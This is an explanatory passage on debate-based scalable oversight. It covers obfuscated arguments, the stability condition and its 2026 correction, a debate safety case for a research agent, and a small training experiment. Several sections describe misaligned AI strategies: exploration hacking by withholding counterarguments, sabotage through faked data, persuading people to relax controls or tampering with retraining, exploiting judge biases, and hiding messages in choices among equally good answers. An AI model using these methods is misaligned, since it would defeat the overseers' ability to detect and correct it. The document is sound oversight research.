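A reader of the overview by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob does not. In the ten-subclaim example, suppose Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Alice picks the false one and says that 0.9 is too high, and the judge rules that the subclaim is false. She wins 0.9, about twice the 0.444 she would have earned from an honest Bob for a true answer. The ruling refutes her own argument, but she still wins because the reward depends on who was right about the probability.

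Partial knowledge also helps Alice. If she can narrow the flaw down to five of the ten subclaims, the other five are certainly true, and she gains 0.1 by saying that 0.9 is too low for one of them. If Bob had the same knowledge, he would have given those five a probability of 1 and the possibly flawed ones 0.8, and she would have gained nothing.

Irving replied that the two debaters are assumed to have the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same or similar language models. The reader objected that the paper did not mention this. Irving was surprised that the word "heuristic" did not appear in the final text, and explained that the paper expresses the assumption through a set of functions that both debaters can call. Bob's circuit can call Alice's strategy at every gate, so he can find out which subclaim she would pick and which way she would bet if he gave every subclaim a probability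 of 0.9, and then adjust his probabilities.

Equal ability is not enough, because Alice writes the subclaims and may know how she made them. She could multiply two large primes and claim that the product has no factor in any of ten intervals. Alice knows which interval contains the smaller prime, but an equally capable Bob who sees only the product cannot factor it to find out. Irving therefore requires that the debaters be similar and that Bob be able to see Alice's thoughts or the context in which she works. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects that she can steer some arguments in ways Bob cannot defend against. The protocol doesn't test whether Bob knows what Alice knows, so the people who set up the training have to ensure that he does.

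## Which true arguments survive: the stability condition and its correction in 2026

The soundness theorem limits what Alice can gain from a false answer, however fragile her argument is. But the guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims cannot produce an error larger than ρ in the probability of the main claim.

### From errors in the parts to an error in the whole

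The split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if replacing the true subclaim answers with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε, makes the combined answer wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated, including when several subclaims always fail together. Complexity theorists call the smallest such ρ the fractional block sensitivity of the split.

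Suppose the combination rule counts votes, m subclaims support the correct answer, and at least k of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. On average, at most mε of them are wrong, so the chance that k or more are wrong is at most mε/k. This bound can be reached when errors always occur exactly k at a time, so ρ = m/k.

The table applies this to four arguments. The last two columns give the average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice, 1/ρ^(d+1), if every split in the debate has the same ρ.

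| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Reward with one split | Reward with four splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most trials succeeded (3 of 3 did) | 2 of 3 | 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.13 |
| Most studies found an effect (200 of 300 did) | 50 of 200 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| Most studies found an effect (50 of 99 did) | 1 of 50 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.000000003 |
| Ten steps all hold (all ten do) | 1 of 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

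The first three arguments use the same majority rule, so ρ depends on both the rule and how the evidence was split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a common check in meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. A result of 50 to 49 fails that check, and a result of 200 to 100 passes it easily.

For a conjunction, a claim that all q of its subclaims hold, ρ is q when the claim is true. It is also q for a claim that an odd number of q subclaims hold, because any single error reverses the answer. But conjunctions are fragile only when they are true. If one of the ten steps is false and Alice correctly answers no, Bob can make the conclusion look true only by being wrong about that step, so ρ is 1 and Alice's argument is about as robust as an argument can be.

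The organisers of a debate must choose ρ in advance. If they choose 4, the guarantee no longer covers the 50-to-49 majority or the ten steps. It still covers the three trials, but the honest reward with one split falls from 0.444 to 0.0625.

### Ten true steps and a false doubt

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten steps, all of them true, and the organisers set ρ to 1.5 with one split. Bob can then assign probability 0 to the conclusion and 0.9 to each step. Alice then gets 0.1 instead of the 0.444 that Bob would have lost to her by reporting honestly.

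Alice does even worse against a different lie. Bob first gives the main claim a probability of 0.99, and honest Alice says this is too low, since the claim is true. He then says that exactly one step is false. Her initial reward averages 0.44, but she loses 2/3 × 0.99 = 0.66 in round 1 and wins back only 0.1 at the end. She finishes with −0.12, even though her answer and its ten steps are true. She could decline to bet against a figure as high as 0.99, but she cannot raise the 0.1 she gets for a true answer against Bob's simpler lie.

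With ρ set to 10, the stakes are 0.1 in round 1 and 1 in the last round. Bob still loses 0.1 with the simpler lie, but he now loses only 0.01 if he is honest. With the 0.99 lie he loses 0.0099 − 0.099 + 0.1 = 0.0109, which is also slightly more than he loses with honesty. Alice's guarantee holds again, but it is now an average of 0.01, while a single bet in the last round can win or lose almost 1. Detecting a difference that small in training would take many debates.

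Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. Alice needs only one stable way to split the question, and training should teach her to prefer it because she loses on average with the others.

This separation of usefulness from safety depends on Bob adapting to Alice. If he always gave 0 to fragile claims, Alice could switch to the false answer "no", which would match his 0 and earn her the full 0.444. If Bob adapted, he would then raise his probability to 1, and her reward would disappear.

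### How the losses cancel

The completeness proof compares what Alice gains in each round with the most she can lose. The table shows this comparison for two splits. E₂ is Bob's error on the original question, and E₁ and E₀ are his errors on the claims that Alice pursues in rounds 1 and 0. Her largest loss is the stake times the highest chance that his new distribution produces the wrong outcome, which is ρ times his error on the next claim.

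| Round | Gain from Bob's earlier error | Largest loss from his new distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | r² × E₂ | r × E₁ |
| 1 | r × E₁ | E₀ |
| 0 | E₀ | 0 |

Each loss is no larger than the gain in the row below it, and a longer debate only adds rows. The amount Alice keeps from her bets is at least as large as the initial reward she loses because of Bob's error.

This calculation depends on two conditions. The first is that the debaters can prove the claim, which means Alice must know the true answer to every subclaim. Otherwise she could not find the largest error or bet in the right direction. The second is stability, which gives the entries in the right-hand column.

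The ten true steps show what happens when stability fails. With one split and r = 2/3, the loss in round 1 can reach 2/3 × 10 × E₀, or about 6.7 × E₀, while the gain in the last round is only E₀. Bob's simpler lie has E₁ = 1 and E₀ = 0.1, so Alice loses her whole gain of 0.667 in round 1 and recovers only 0.1 from the judge's ruling.

### The error in the first version

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras submitted the first version of their paper on 16 June 2025. The corrected version, dated 23 July 2026, adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as authors. According to a footnote in the corrected version, the main theorem was wrong because of how the paper had defined stability, and the three new authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities instead of conditional probabilities.

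In the 2025 rules, the random source drew the answers to the subclaims one after another. Bob's probability for each subclaim depended on the answers already drawn, which could be false because they came from his own distribution. When Alice picked a subclaim, that conditional probability went into the next round.

The obfuscated argument from the previous section shows why this matters. The main claim is false, one of the ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob again says that exactly one subclaim, chosen uniformly at random, is false. His conditional probabilities that each subclaim is true are then 9/10, 8/9 and so on, until the draw produces the false one. By the tenth subclaim, his probability is 1 if the false one has already been drawn and 0 otherwise.

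Alice always picks the tenth subclaim. One time in ten, Bob gives it a probability of 0. She says this is too low and is right nine times out of ten, so she gains 0.9 on average. In the other nine cases he gives it a probability of 1. She says this is too high and is right one time in ten, so she gains 0.1 on average. Overall she gains 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per debate from a false argument whose flaw she cannot locate. The same sequence of probabilities had come up in the human debates of 2020, and it can end with an honest debater giving 0% to a true claim.

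If Bob's marginal probability goes into the next round instead, it is 0.9 whatever the draw produced, and Alice's average gain is zero. The guarantee for an honest Alice must then also refer to marginals, since his errors in these are what she can bet on. This makes stability harder to achieve, as the three successful trials show:

- **Conditional probabilities:** Bob's probability for each trial must stay within 0.1 of the truth, whatever the draw produced for the earlier trials. His errors can then coincide only about as often as independent errors would. The chance that at least two of the three trials come out as failures is at most 0.028.
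- **Marginal probabilities:** Bob only has to give each trial a probability of at least 0.9 overall. He can say that the trials fail in pairs, with a probability of 0.05 for each of the three pairs. The chance that at least two fail is then 0.15.

Under the 2025 definition, the second kind of doubt was not a small error. Once the first trial has failed in the draw, Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that the second failed too, which is far from the truth.

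The earlier definition also required ρ to be below 1, and the main theorem set it to 1/2. An error in the subclaims therefore had to produce a smaller error in the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, believing each subclaim with 90% probability should lead to believing the main claim with 95%. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that errors could overturn, because Bob can put all his doubt into one scenario in which enough subclaims fail together to change the conclusion. If he gives each subclaim 90%, he can always justify a probability of 90% for the main claim, and often a lower one.

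The revision also changed the stakes. In 2025 the ratio r was ε × (1 − ρ)/4, where ε was a fixed error size that Alice could ignore. The proof relied on the last round in which Bob's error exceeded ε, where the stake had to be large enough to outweigh everything Alice might have lost in earlier rounds. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, r was 1/80, so each stake was 80 times the one before, and the honest reward with one split was 1/6,400. The corrected proof needs no such threshold, and under it an argument with ρ = 1.5 earns 0.444.

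### Can independent evidence make an argument stable?

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a broad class of stable arguments. They stated that if enough independent evidence supports every claim the judge has to rule on, some version of the argument is stable. Their proof adapted John von Neumann's 1956 construction for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. That construction replaces each part with several copies and takes a majority vote at every stage.

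In the first version of the technical paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required each question to the judge to be replaced by s separate questions. Each of these had to be almost certain to give the correct answer, regardless of the other answers. Evidence that is right two-thirds of the time would also work if there were correspondingly more of it. The amount needed multiplies with every level of the argument, so with votes among three at each of four levels, every question to the judge needs 3⁴ = 81 pieces of evidence.

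The judge also has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, and asking more questions of the same kind cannot establish this. Three studies may seem to confirm each other when all three used the same faulty data. Wrongly assuming independence here affects safety as well as usefulness, because the majority vote replaces the original question. If the 81 pieces share a mistake, the debate can correctly report what the majority supports and still answer the original question wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how a judge could recognise independence in general.

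The theorem guarantees a ρ of 1/2 under the definition by conditional probabilities. To see how majority votes work under the 2025 definition, suppose nine independent studies support each of Alice's ten steps, all 90 studies are right, and a step holds if most of its studies are right. With ε = 0.1, the chance that at least five of a step's nine studies come out wrong is at most 0.09%. The chance that any of the ten steps fails is therefore below 0.9%, well under the 5% limit, so the argument passes. Without the studies, the argument would have failed, because the chance of an error somewhere in the ten steps could have reached 65%.

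Under the corrected definition, Bob can say that one of the ten steps, chosen at random, has five wrong studies among its nine. If he is right, the conclusion is certainly false, but he still gives each study a 94.4% probability of being correct. Without the studies, he had to give each step a probability of 90%. The extra evidence raises ρ from 10 to 18 and reduces what Alice can win on her last bet from 0.1 to 0.056.

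Bob's story is implausible if the studies are independent, because five errors among nine studies would then be a remarkable coincidence, and he claims that it always happens. But the judge rules on only one study, and Alice can bet only on that study's marginal probability, so neither can challenge the claim that the errors occur together. Another way of using independent evidence might avoid this problem.

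Evidence that bears directly on the main claim does better. If nine studies all support a conclusion and a majority is enough, ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. With 99 unanimous studies ρ is 1.98, and it stays below 2 however many unanimous studies are added. Having more studies doesn't lower ρ, but it means some can disagree without raising ρ much. If ten of the 99 disagree, ρ is 89/40, or about 2.2.

### Barnes's objection

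Beth Barnes, who had led the human debates in which obfuscated arguments appeared, commented in 2025 on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview. The technical work impressed her, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version, but the 2026 revision has the same title.

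She had always seen completeness as the difficulty, and her main point was that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. The honest physics arguments of 2020 were often long and failed if any one of many steps failed, so they are conjunctions with a large ρ. The protocol rejects them along with the obfuscated ones.

Jacob Pfau replied that someone who already saw the problem this way might learn little from the result, but he imagined it should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. The two positions are compatible, because the protocol accepts stable honest arguments, which include the 200-to-100 majority but probably few of the arguments that worried Barnes.

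One of two hopes Barnes saw was that the problem may be rare in practice. Dishonest debaters may find it hard to obfuscate an arbitrary claim, or there may usually be a short and stable honest argument for whatever the debaters know. She suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. In one she took from Paul Christiano, called unsupervised translation, a model learns to translate without having seen any translated texts. It may choose a word because of patterns across millions of sentences, which no short argument would convey.

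The other hope is a protocol that accounts for how the debaters understand the subject. In some arguments, they could easily say which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma about a primality test is right, but they have no comparable way to judge which interval contains a factor. A protocol that could distinguish these cases could accept long, fragile arguments when the debaters would be able to locate a flaw. It would still miss whatever a model has learned but cannot support with an argument people understand.

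Irving agreed with her comment. He thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers had not studied them in detail. He wanted more debates with human participants and datasets built to provoke the problem. Barnes favoured testing whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question reach the right answer very reliably. Experiments that only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

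Pfau agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and proposed a test. The debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X, which the judge cannot see, and debate whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, much as a researcher would when giving advice. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

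### Short arguments, and answers the prover can give

Another reader asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof that needs all its steps. Stability also trades off against compactness. In her view, what matters is how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is dishonest.

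The corrected definition no longer excludes all conjunctions, since ρ can exceed 1, but the honest reward shrinks as they get longer. If a proof has N steps, all of them needed, then ρ^d equals N however Alice divides it into equal parts. With splits into ten, a proof of 1,000 steps takes three splits, and the honest reward is 1/10⁴. With splits into two, a proof of 1,024 steps takes ten splits, and the reward is 1/2,048. A judge who checked one random step of a proof this long would find a single error in about one debate out of 1,000, so the stated probabilities don't make the reward any larger than random checking would. A proof of ten steps gives a reward of 0.01, which may be tolerable.

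Irving added that Alice must also be able to answer the subclaims. Otherwise, a trick from complexity theory would make the stability requirement easy to satisfy. The trick turns a yes-or-no problem into polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, so an error in one place now shows up almost everywhere, and each point can serve as a separate piece of evidence. But computing the polynomials' values may be far beyond Alice's abilities.

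RSA-2048 gives a simpler example. Honest Alice says the number is composite because one of ten intervals contains a factor. This argument has a ρ of 1, since Bob can overturn it only by doubting the one interval that contains a factor. Alice doesn't know which interval that is, so she can't tell which of his probabilities is wrong. She needs an argument she can follow herself, such as a proof that the Miller-Rabin test works, along with the result of running it.

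That argument is again a conjunction, but a proof-checking program such as Lean could verify every step of the proof. The length of the proof would then no longer reduce Alice's reward, because the debate could treat the whole theorem as one subclaim. Someone would still have to write the proof in Lean and check that the formal statement means the same as the original. The debaters could dispute in ordinary words whether the two have the same meaning.

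This would help less with the physics arguments of 2020. Lean could check a derivation from Bernoulli's principle, but in the debate about the two pipes, Barnes was unsure whether the principle applied to the water in them.

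## 2025: what else must hold before debate can support a safety claim

The theorems about prover-estimator debate describe two debaters who already play the game well and a judge whose answers are correct by definition. To rely on the protocol, an AI company would also have to show that its training produces such debaters, that its judges are good enough, and that the remaining errors can do little harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out this longer argument a month before the protocol appeared.

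In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The four researchers, then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, called theirs a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. They left some evidence boxes in their diagrams blank and did not think anyone could make a strong case this way at the time.

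### A research agent in a closed data centre

The imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take people one to two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger considered is sabotage, for example through faked data.

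The company trains the agent by debate beforehand and continues to debate its actions and retrain it during use. Before anyone relies on a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper has to come out true every time. The developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
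2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε during use, because training continues.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Bob's probabilities bear on the second claim and on part of the first. For the first, the developer must prove that a suitable pair of debaters of reasonable size exists, and show that training finds it. The soundness theorem provides the proof if the very large estimator it constructs counts as reasonable in size. As evidence about training, Buhl and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly solve games of this kind when all strategies fit in a table. They call this evidence weak, since a neural network's strategies do not fit in a table.

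A model might also engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, but they say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. One commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch thought that ruling it out contained most of the difficulty of alignment. If a model knows a password that people could check, trial and error will almost never produce it, so a full solution would have to make the model volunteer whatever it knows.

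The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 1%, and sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions. Runs then average at most 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one run would be practically impossible. But an agent that misbehaved 50 times in every fifth run and never in the others would also average 10, so the developer needs further reason to think that errors don't cluster. One of the researchers conceded in the forum discussion that the fourth claim was the weakest part, especially because the agent might persuade people to relax the set-up or tamper with its own retraining.

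*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general, arguing that researchers tend to use them to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which prescribes how to train the agent and how to supervise it afterwards.

### The computation that debate is meant to shorten

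To defend the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a computation they call M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask the judge about every branch. Running M would take far too much computation. The developer has to show that debate gives the same answers as M apart from small errors, and that M's answers are true even with small errors in them.

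Bob's probabilities help with the first part. When an argument is obfuscated, ordinary recursive debate and M disagree, because M would examine every subclaim and find the flaw. The probabilities don't help with the second part, and M's answers could be false for several reasons. One is that stability, which is a condition here too, may not hold. Another is that people may know some truths only from long experience, which is a particular worry in AI research, where much depends on taste.

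Ambiguous words are another problem. In the iceberg debate of 2020, each of two steps in a false argument was true under a different meaning of "the iceberg". A judge who sees each step separately may choose the meaning that makes it true, and so accept both. If Bob predicts these rulings correctly, he assigns a probability of 1 to both steps, and therefore to the false conclusion. If he assigns the conclusion a probability of 0, Alice wins her bets against him.

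M would make the same mistake, because it also treats each claim separately. In 2020, the remedy was cross-examination. In prover-estimator debate, the copy of Alice that supplies evidence in the last round has not seen the debate, but nobody checks whether it uses a word the same way in different subclaims. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol can combine the two methods.

### A judge who prefers good news

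Random mistakes by the judge average out over training, but systematic ones do not. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's overview thought that if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable, Bob would lose whatever he did.

The example of the three drug trials shows how. Assume that both groups in each trial are the same size and that every patient either recovers or stays ill. Alice can then word each result in two equivalent ways:

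- More patients recovered with the drug than without it.
- More patients stayed ill without the drug than with it.

Suppose the judge accepts the first wording for all three trials and rejects the second. Bob has to give a probability for the main claim before he sees which wording Alice will use. His best choice is 0.5, because if he says 1, she says it is too high and uses the second wording, and if he says 0, she says it is too low and uses the first.

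With one split and stakes of 2/3 and 1, that still loses him 1/3 on her bets. If Alice uses the first wording and Bob predicts that the judge will accept all three subclaims, his new distribution contradicts his earlier 0.5, and she wins 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3. If he stays consistent with 0.5, the highest probability he can give all three trials is 2/3. The judge then accepts whichever she picks, and she wins 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. His loss is the same whether he contradicts himself or disagrees with the judge.

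Alice also receives half of the initial reward of 0.444, so her total averages 0.556, which is more than the 0.444 she could earn with an honest Bob and an unbiased judge. She gets this total whether she answers yes or no, so she has no reason to find out whether the drug works.

Irving replied that safety depends on two separate questions: whether the full computation is safe even with small errors in it, and whether training for debate produces a result close to that computation. A biased judge alone can make the answer to the first question no. In the drug example, M's answer is yes with one wording and no with the other, so the debate has no correct answer to reach, and changing Bob's scoring formula would not create one.

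A bias that doesn't depend on wording may be harder to notice. Suppose judges always believe that a new safety method works. Bob can predict this, so he gives the claim a probability of 1, and Alice earns the normal reward for a false "yes". Everyone has been consistent, and her average payoff looks the same as after successful training. Irving thought this case mattered because many organisations plan to use such methods to automate safety research, and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

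Checking a finished paper repeatedly has the same weakness. If each debate independently missed a false paper 5% of the time, all three debates would miss one false paper in 8,000. But a bias that misleads the judge in one debate is likely to mislead it in the other two.

Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggested testing judges in trial debates on mathematics, where the right answer is known, but success there may not carry over to other subjects. Earlier experiments may also have made judges look better than they are. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They found that the human evaluators had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that probably contributed to the results and that shrinks as models improve.

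### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for a protocol that tolerates some bias. He assumed that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. His protocol lets Bob choose a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge is asked a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

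If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε fraction of questions. If ε is 1% and the judge errs on less than 1% of questions, Bob can mark and correct all of the errors. He can also use his allowance dishonestly, so Alice needs arguments with some redundancy. Irving was unsure how much of this would hold for debaters with limited computation.

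The 1% must refer to a particular set of questions, and the two obvious choices are the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters put to the judge. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong in every debate if Alice learns to steer each one towards that 1%, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety. The second set is easy to collect from the debates, but the judges' reliability on it remains an assumption.

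Bob's rule would be too long to write down, so Irving borrowed a device from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, when the debate starts. For each question to the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to mark the question. Cliff cannot adapt his answers to the course of the debate, and the organisers can check a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff must work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to build up the rule gradually as the debate proceeds.

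Wei Dai, a reader of the post, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many questions have no known answer. Irving gave two options. Larger teams of experts with more time could answer some questions again, to estimate roughly how often ordinary judges are wrong. Or the organisers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it a little. He said the second option was not amazing. It sets the tolerance for error according to how much lost progress the company can tolerate, and the true error rate may be higher.

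Another objection in the comments concerned narrow subjects. Suppose drug trials make up 0.5% of all questions. With ε at 1%, a Bob who knows the debate's topic can mark every question about drug trials and rewrite all the answers. None of Alice's arguments about them then survive, even if the judges have no bias on the subject. In the version with Cliff, the protocol copies Bob after the debate's question is known, so he can concentrate his allowance like this. A bias like the one about tone has the opposite problem, because it may affect half of all questions, far more than any useful ε would cover.

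### True claims chosen for a bad reason

Even with a perfect judge, a debater may have many true answers to choose from. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, consider tasks such as writing code or giving research advice, where a misaligned system could always pick a correct answer that also serves a hidden purpose. It could favour a program design that will be easy to attack later, or use its choice of answer to pass a message to another copy of itself. If 1,024 answers are equally good, choosing one can carry 10 bits, so a hundred such choices can carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of text.

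Scoring Bob's probabilities does not prevent this. Suppose Alice can support a true answer with any of 1,024 sets of subclaims, all of them true and equally stable. An honest Bob gives every subclaim a probability of 1, and the judge confirms the subclaim Alice picks. She receives the same reward whichever set she used, so training doesn't affect which set she chooses. A bet earns a reward only if Bob is wrong about whether a claim is true, and here he is right about all of them.

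The final check in the safety case consists of questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues note that this might miss a claim that is true but subtly misleading. Debating each action that goes into the paper would help somewhat, but many choices that each look harmless could still add up to harm.

Pfau and Irving propose a game that forces Alice to choose at random. Bob secretly marks some possible answers as bad, and then Alice answers. If her answer is unmarked, she wins. If it is marked, Bob wins if he can produce an unmarked answer of similar quality. With eight equally good answers, Bob does best by picking one at random to leave unmarked and marking the rest. Alice also does best by choosing at random, because Bob would learn to mark any answer she favoured. She then wins one time in eight.

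If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart of similar quality, choosing at random makes at least half of Alice's answers harmless. A commenter objected that half is a poor target, and that Bob could mark the harmless answers and so push a well-meaning Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that Alice would at least find it hard to pursue one hidden goal over a long series of answers. If sabotage required a particular choice between two equally good options 20 times in a row, random choices would produce it about once in a million attempts. According to the reply, the game would need a very strong assumption in settings where one bad answer would be a disaster.

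The commenter preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a person would have written at the same point, which discourages choices that look strange to people. The objection in reply was that this penalty requires a steady supply of human work and ties the model to human ability.

The same discussion raised doubts about one of the examples, in which a system gives sound research advice but leaves out a problem that the researchers have overlooked. If the judge would recognise the problem once it was pointed out, they would prefer advice that mentions it in a direct comparison, so the two answers are not equally good. Debate can help in such cases by asking which of two plans is better, but not when the judge sees no difference between them even after the best possible explanation.

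### Probabilities without an opponent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which also outputs probabilities and is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If one theory has a weight of 0.7 and gives a claim a 90% probability, and another has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 20%, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

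Bob's opponent earns reward by finding mistakes in his probabilities. Scientist AI has no such opponent, so there is no player who might steer a judge towards a weak spot or choose true claims for a hidden reason. But there is also no player searching for questions on which the probabilities are wrong, so the designers need another way to find overconfidence on subjects where data are scarce.

Iterated amplification, which combines a model's answers to easier questions, has no opponent either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe obfuscation as a weakness of many recursive approaches, and amplification can fail on RSA-2048 even when no one is trying to deceive. A model that answers "no factor" for each of ten intervals is right about nine of them, but the combined answers wrongly imply that the number is prime. Giving each answer a probability of 0.9 corrects this error only if the model also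 knows how the ten answers depend on one another.

Three of the four people who wrote the safety case returned to this difficulty a year later. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that are correlated. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing its own goals, and each using a method with a 10% chance of missing a system that is. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%.

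In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob can express such a dependence in his joint distribution. But the judge rules on only one subclaim, so no ruling tests whether the papers would fail together. The protocol also requires every subclaim to be true or false, while in a safety assessment the answer to a smaller question is often a probability. Bowkis and colleagues add that experts still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is to the system being assessed. They suggest testing AI systems on sets of correlated events, which would directly measure a skill Bob needs.

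Irving and Pfau helped found Resolution, a research organisation announced in June 2026. It lists debate, amplification and Scientist AI as methods it wants to study, and its founders write that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He had been more hopeful in 2025, when he and his co-authors wrote that they believed the forthcoming protocol avoided the problem. In the interview he also said that current models can argue back and forth for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, so today's experiments may not yet encounter the obstacles that the theory predicts.

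## 2026: the first attempt to train models with the protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that good strategies for Alice and Bob exist, but not that training will find them. In a paper for an AAAI symposium in summer 2026, Guan and Hou tested whether it does by training small language models to play the prover and the estimator. Neither model learned its role. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, and the prover hardly changed.

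### Small debaters and a large judge

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the players then followed the prover-estimator protocol. Once a claim was simple enough, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked it several times, and the majority verdict counted.

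Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou later tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion. In each round of training, the players held three debates on every claim in a batch. The estimator learned from every round and the prover only from every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

The estimator was trained to lower its Brier score against the larger models' labels for the subclaims. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The prover's reward favoured subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and splits that led to correct answers, but the paper doesn't give the reward formula.

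In the theoretical protocol, Bob loses whatever Alice wins, and the judge rules on one claim per debate. Guan and Hou instead trained their estimator on labels for its subclaims, which should make learning easier. But this training needs a judge who can label the subclaims, and nobody can do that for intervals that may contain a factor of RSA-2048. So even a complete success would have shown only that an estimator can learn when the answers are available.

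The estimator could also give each subclaim its own probability, as if the subclaims were independent, instead of stating a joint distribution. An estimator that does this cannot express that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and Alice can exploit this limitation in the theoretical game.

Guan and Hou present the majority vote over several checks as their version of the stability requirement. Voting makes the verdicts less noisy, but stability concerns how strongly the main claim depends on its subclaims. A conclusion that needs ten true steps is just as fragile when a judge checks each step five times.

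### Noise where learning should be

For comparison, Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 held-out questions without training either model, and averaged the Brier score over every three debates. The averages fluctuated. Some were zero because the estimator had failed to write a valid probability and so received no score, although a zero normally means perfect prediction.

Averages over so few debates would be noisy for almost any estimator. Suppose each of three debates contributes one claim, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. The average Brier score is 0.01 if all three claims are true, 0.28 if one is false, 0.54 if two are false and 0.81 if all three are false. Noise of this size would hide an improvement of a few hundredths in such a curve.

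With training switched on, the estimator's score had fewer of the highest peaks and stayed in a somewhat narrower range, but it did not steadily improve. Its accuracy hovered around 0.6, which is hard to interpret because Guan and Hou do not report how many subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator that called every subclaim true would also reach 0.6. A Brier score of 0.25 is a more useful baseline, because any estimator can get it by always answering 0.5.

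The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, with a few brief positive spikes. Guan and Hou also tracked how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, and this distance stayed almost constant. They concluded that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same way. One reason may be that the prover was updated only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations contains only 20 prover updates.

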